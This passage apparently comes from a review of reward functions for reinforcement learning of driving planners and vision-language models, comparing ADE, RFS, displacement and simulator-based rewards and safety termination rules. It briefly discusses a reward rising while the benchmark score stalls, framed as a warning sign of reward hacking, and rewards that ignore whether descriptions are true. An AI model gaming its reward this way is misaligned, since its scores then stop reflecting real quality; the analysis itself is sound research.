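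Tan, Chitta and colleagues (2025) used minus ADE as the only reward in *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Before choosing a plan, their model LCDrive proposes trial actions and predicts where nearby road users will be. The table shows how the reward affected LCDrive and a version that skipped this reasoning but received the exact recent positions of nearby road users.

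| Result | LCDrive, before and after | No reasoning, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ADE (meters) | 1.668 → 1.626 | 1.393 → 1.397 |
| Plans leaving the road within 5 s | 3.5% → 3.3% | 3.1% → 4.2% |
| Plans with a collision within 5 s | 1.6% → 0.8% | 1.2% → 1.7% |

LCDrive's collision rate nearly halved, although its ADE improved by only 2.5 percent. The other model's ADE barely changed, yet it left the road and collided more often. ADE alone would have revealed neither change. A plan that stops half a meter too late may hit the car ahead while adding very little to the average error.

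The reward had no safety term, so it didn't ensure that LCDrive's collisions would fall. Tan and colleagues conclude that this kind of training helps only a model that reasons about what will happen next. That may be right, but they tested few models, and the collision check uses recorded traffic that doesn't react to the plan.

Oh (2025), in *LaViPlan*, trained a vision-language model to draw a path through images of roadworks. The reward for accuracy was

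−log(1 + ADE) − log(1 + FDE),

with both errors measured in the image. Because of perspective, an error of ten pixels covers much more road in the distance than near the car. The logarithm also makes each further improvement worth more as the error shrinks. Going from an ADE of 2 to 1 adds 0.41 to the reward, while going from 10 to 9 adds 0.10. A training run could therefore gain more by polishing good paths than by repairing bad ones.

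The trained model had an ADE of 3.62 percent of the image size on mostly straight paths and 4.83 percent on curved ones, compared with 4.52 and 5.66 percent for the same base model trained only by copying examples. But its written descriptions of the scene got worse by the paper's measures. The share that contradicted a human description rose from 29.9 to 33.1 percent, and the share that followed from one fell from 44.8 to 37.7 percent. Oh argues that the new descriptions are shorter and focus more on hazards. The reward depended on the format of the descriptions but not on whether they were true, so it did little to keep them accurate.

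Neither of these papers reports RFS. AutoVLA used ADE as its reward on Waymo's data, and it can be compared with Poutine, which Rowe and colleagues trained on RFS using fewer than 500 rated scenes.

| Model | Reward | Test data | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | ADE | Waymo test scenes | RFS 7.56, ADE 2.96 m |
| Poutine | RFS | Waymo test scenes | RFS 7.99 |
| LCDrive | ADE | PhysicalAI-AV | ADE 1.63 m |
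| LaViPlan | ADE and FDE in the image | ROADWork | ADE 3.62% on straight paths |

Poutine's lead over AutoVLA is large for this benchmark, as one would expect if training on RFS improves RFS. But the two models also used different driving data for training and different written prompts, and either difference could explain part of the gap. The other two results use different scenes and units, so they can't be ranked against the first two. A controlled test would train copies of one model, one on each reward, with the same scenes and prompts, and ask people to compare the plans.

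### Mixing the two rewards

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, which trained one planner with and without displacement in the reward. For Waymo's rated scenes, the full reward is, apart from a constant that has no effect on training,

RFS − 2 · ADE,

where ADE measures the distance to the recorded path. One meter of displacement therefore cancels two points of RFS. Suppose the recorded path has an RFS of 8 and another plan matches a trajectory that raters gave a 10. The second plan earns more than a perfect copy of the recording only if its ADE is below 1 meter. If it overtakes a cyclist that the recorded car followed, it will probably earn less, however much the raters liked it.

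Displacement does fix one flaw in RFS. It covers all 50 points of a plan, so it also penalizes a swerve in the first second.

The training used 479 rated scenes from Waymo's validation set, along with 30,000 scenes from two other datasets. These are the results on the rated scenes and on Waymo's separate test scenes:

| Version | Validation RFS | Validation ADE (5 s) | Test RFS | Test ADE (5 s) |
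|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 7.95 | 2.31 | 7.78 | 2.65 |
| RFS reward without displacement | 8.68 | 2.24 | Not reported | Not reported |
| RFS reward with displacement | 8.45 | 1.27 | 7.91 | 2.67 |

Adding displacement lowered validation RFS by 0.23 and cut validation ADE by almost a meter. It is hard to say whether that was a good trade, because the model trained on those same scenes and ratings. Much of what it learned was specific to those 479 scenes. On the test scenes, the full method's RFS gain was 0.13, about a quarter of its validation gain, and the ADE improvement disappeared.

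The paper acknowledges that the validation result can't show that the model generalizes. Teams have an understandable reason to train on the validation scenes, which are the only ones with public ratings because Waymo keeps the test ratings private. But a team that trains on all of them has none left for checking its progress. Seo and Joa avoided this by setting aside some scenes before training. The split has to be by scene, because two plans for the same scene share the same three rated trajectories.

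Training also halved how often the planner left the road in closed-loop simulation, from 24 to 12 percent of scenes. But the planner made less progress, and its close encounters with other road users rose from 38 to 41 percent of scenes. Close encounters that it caused fell slightly, from 12 to 11 percent. Some passengers would like the more cautious driving and others would find it tiresome, and neither RFS nor displacement measures that preference.

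### Keeping a simulated car near the expert

The rewards so far grade a plan that never gets carried out. Canevaro and colleagues instead train DriveMLP by having it drive in a simulator, so an early mistake changes what it faces next. If δ is the car's distance from the expert at one moment, κ is how far the expert moved in the last step, and v and v_e are the car's and the expert's speeds, the reward is

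0.7 · exp(−δ / 3κ) + 0.3 · exp(−|v − v_e| / 4).

A tiny constant added to κ prevents division by zero. If the car matches the expert's speed but is 5 meters away, the reward is 0.89 when the expert moved 10 meters in the last step and 0.60 when the expert moved 2 meters. Like RFS, the reward allows larger errors at higher speeds, but it treats 5 meters behind the expert and 5 meters to the side as equally bad. When the expert is standing still, κ is near zero and even a small gap removes almost all of the position reward.

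The scaling by κ was essential. When the position reward was minus the raw distance instead, the nuPlan score fell from 86.5 to 47.6 out of 100 in tests where other cars react. Both rewards are highest when the car follows the expert exactly, but the scaled one was far easier to learn from.

The other cars replay their recorded movements, so if the simulated car brakes where the expert didn't, the car behind may drive through it. Three rules therefore end an episode, with a reward of −1, when the recording is no longer a reasonable guide to what the other cars would do. The table shows what happened when Canevaro and colleagues removed each rule.

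| Rule removed | nuPlan score with reacting traffic |
|---|---|
| None | 86.5 |
| Stop after leaving the drivable area | 78.7 |
| Stop after a collision | 79.1 |
| Stop after deviating too far from the expert | 84.1 |

The car loses more than the penalty, because it also loses the rewards it would have earned afterward. Each later reward counts for 0.7 times the one before, so a car that would have kept earning 0.5 per step loses about 1.7 in future reward on top of the penalty. Driving into the box in the road may stay closer to the expert than swerving to the other side, but the method discourages it by ending the episode, which brings both losses.

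Despite its name, the deviation rule checks only speed, not position. It ends the episode when the car travels at more than twice the expert's speed, provided the expert is moving faster than 1 meter per second. A stopped car never triggers it, however far ahead the expert has driven. The distance reward still discourages stopping, but someone who reuses this rule should probably add a limit on position.

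DriveMLP's results are strong for such a small network. The same network scored 32.4 when it only copied recorded actions, and the best earlier planner trained by imitation scored 83.3. Replaying the expert's recorded path scored 82.0, since a recording can't respond when other cars behave differently. So a system trained on closeness to an expert can outscore a replay of the expert's path on a benchmark.

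People still might not prefer DriveMLP's driving. With replayed traffic, it met nuPlan's comfort standard in 87.4 percent of scenes, compared with 92.5 percent for Diffusion Planner, a larger model that it beat overall. It also sometimes cut into the opposite lane on turns or braked late. On 80 unusual scenes from another benchmark, it scored 37, while an older planner scored 49.

During training, the benchmark score leveled off after about 50 million steps, while the reward kept rising until about 80 million. In between, the car's driving became more like the expert's but not measurably better. The score didn't fall, so this isn't reward hacking, but it is a mild form of a familiar warning sign.

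### How well the evidence supports each safeguard

Explicit safety terms are the best-supported way to limit the damage. Removing DriveMLP's rule on collisions or its rule on leaving the road lowered its score by seven to eight points, and collisions were the only feature that by itself improved Tian and Goel's model. LCDrive's reward had no safety term, and collisions fell in one model but rose in another, which shows the risk of leaving safety out. However, nuPlan itself penalizes collisions and leaving the road, so part of DriveMLP's result comes from training on what the benchmark scores. A safety term also covers only the dangers that someone thought to list, and none of these terms would penalize a car for passing a cyclist legally but far too fast.

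The rationale for ending episodes outside the valid region is sound, but the measured benefit is smaller, about 2.4 points for the deviation rule. The method applies only when the system learns by driving step by step. For a reward that scores whole plans, the nearest equivalent is to discard scenes where the recording is a poor guide, such as the seconds before a driver takes over.

The evidence for limiting drift from the starting model is mixed. Tian and Goel's curve shows that too much drift does harm. Oh trained with a KL penalty but ran no comparison that isolates its effect, and Tan and colleagues got their best results without a KL penalty. Most such penalties limit changes in action probabilities, which Laidlaw and colleagues found less reliable than penalizing changes in the situations a system reaches. A drift limit is worth having when the starting model is already good, but its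 strength has to be tuned using a measure other than the reward.

Using several rated references should help when there is more than one good way to drive, because the reward no longer requires matching the recorded one. The evidence from training is weak, however. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* gained 0.13 on unseen scenes, but this was measured by the same score it had trained on, and FluidTest's annotators flagged a reimplementation of Poutine more often than either of the other planners. Nobody has yet compared one reference with three while holding everything else fixed.

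New human evaluations are the only safeguard that can find a fault shared by the reward and the benchmark. None of the five training studies covered here had people compare the driving before and after training. Li and colleagues made that comparison for their aggressive driving model, and the annotators' judgments contradicted the best-of-K displacement error.

The time needed is a poor reason to leave this out. Tian and Goel's figure of 633 days was for labeling an entire training set. Even at the slowest pace in their timing study, one person could compare 200 pairs in under two and a half hours. Careful judgments about riding in the car would take longer, and several people should judge each pair, but the work would still take days rather than years.
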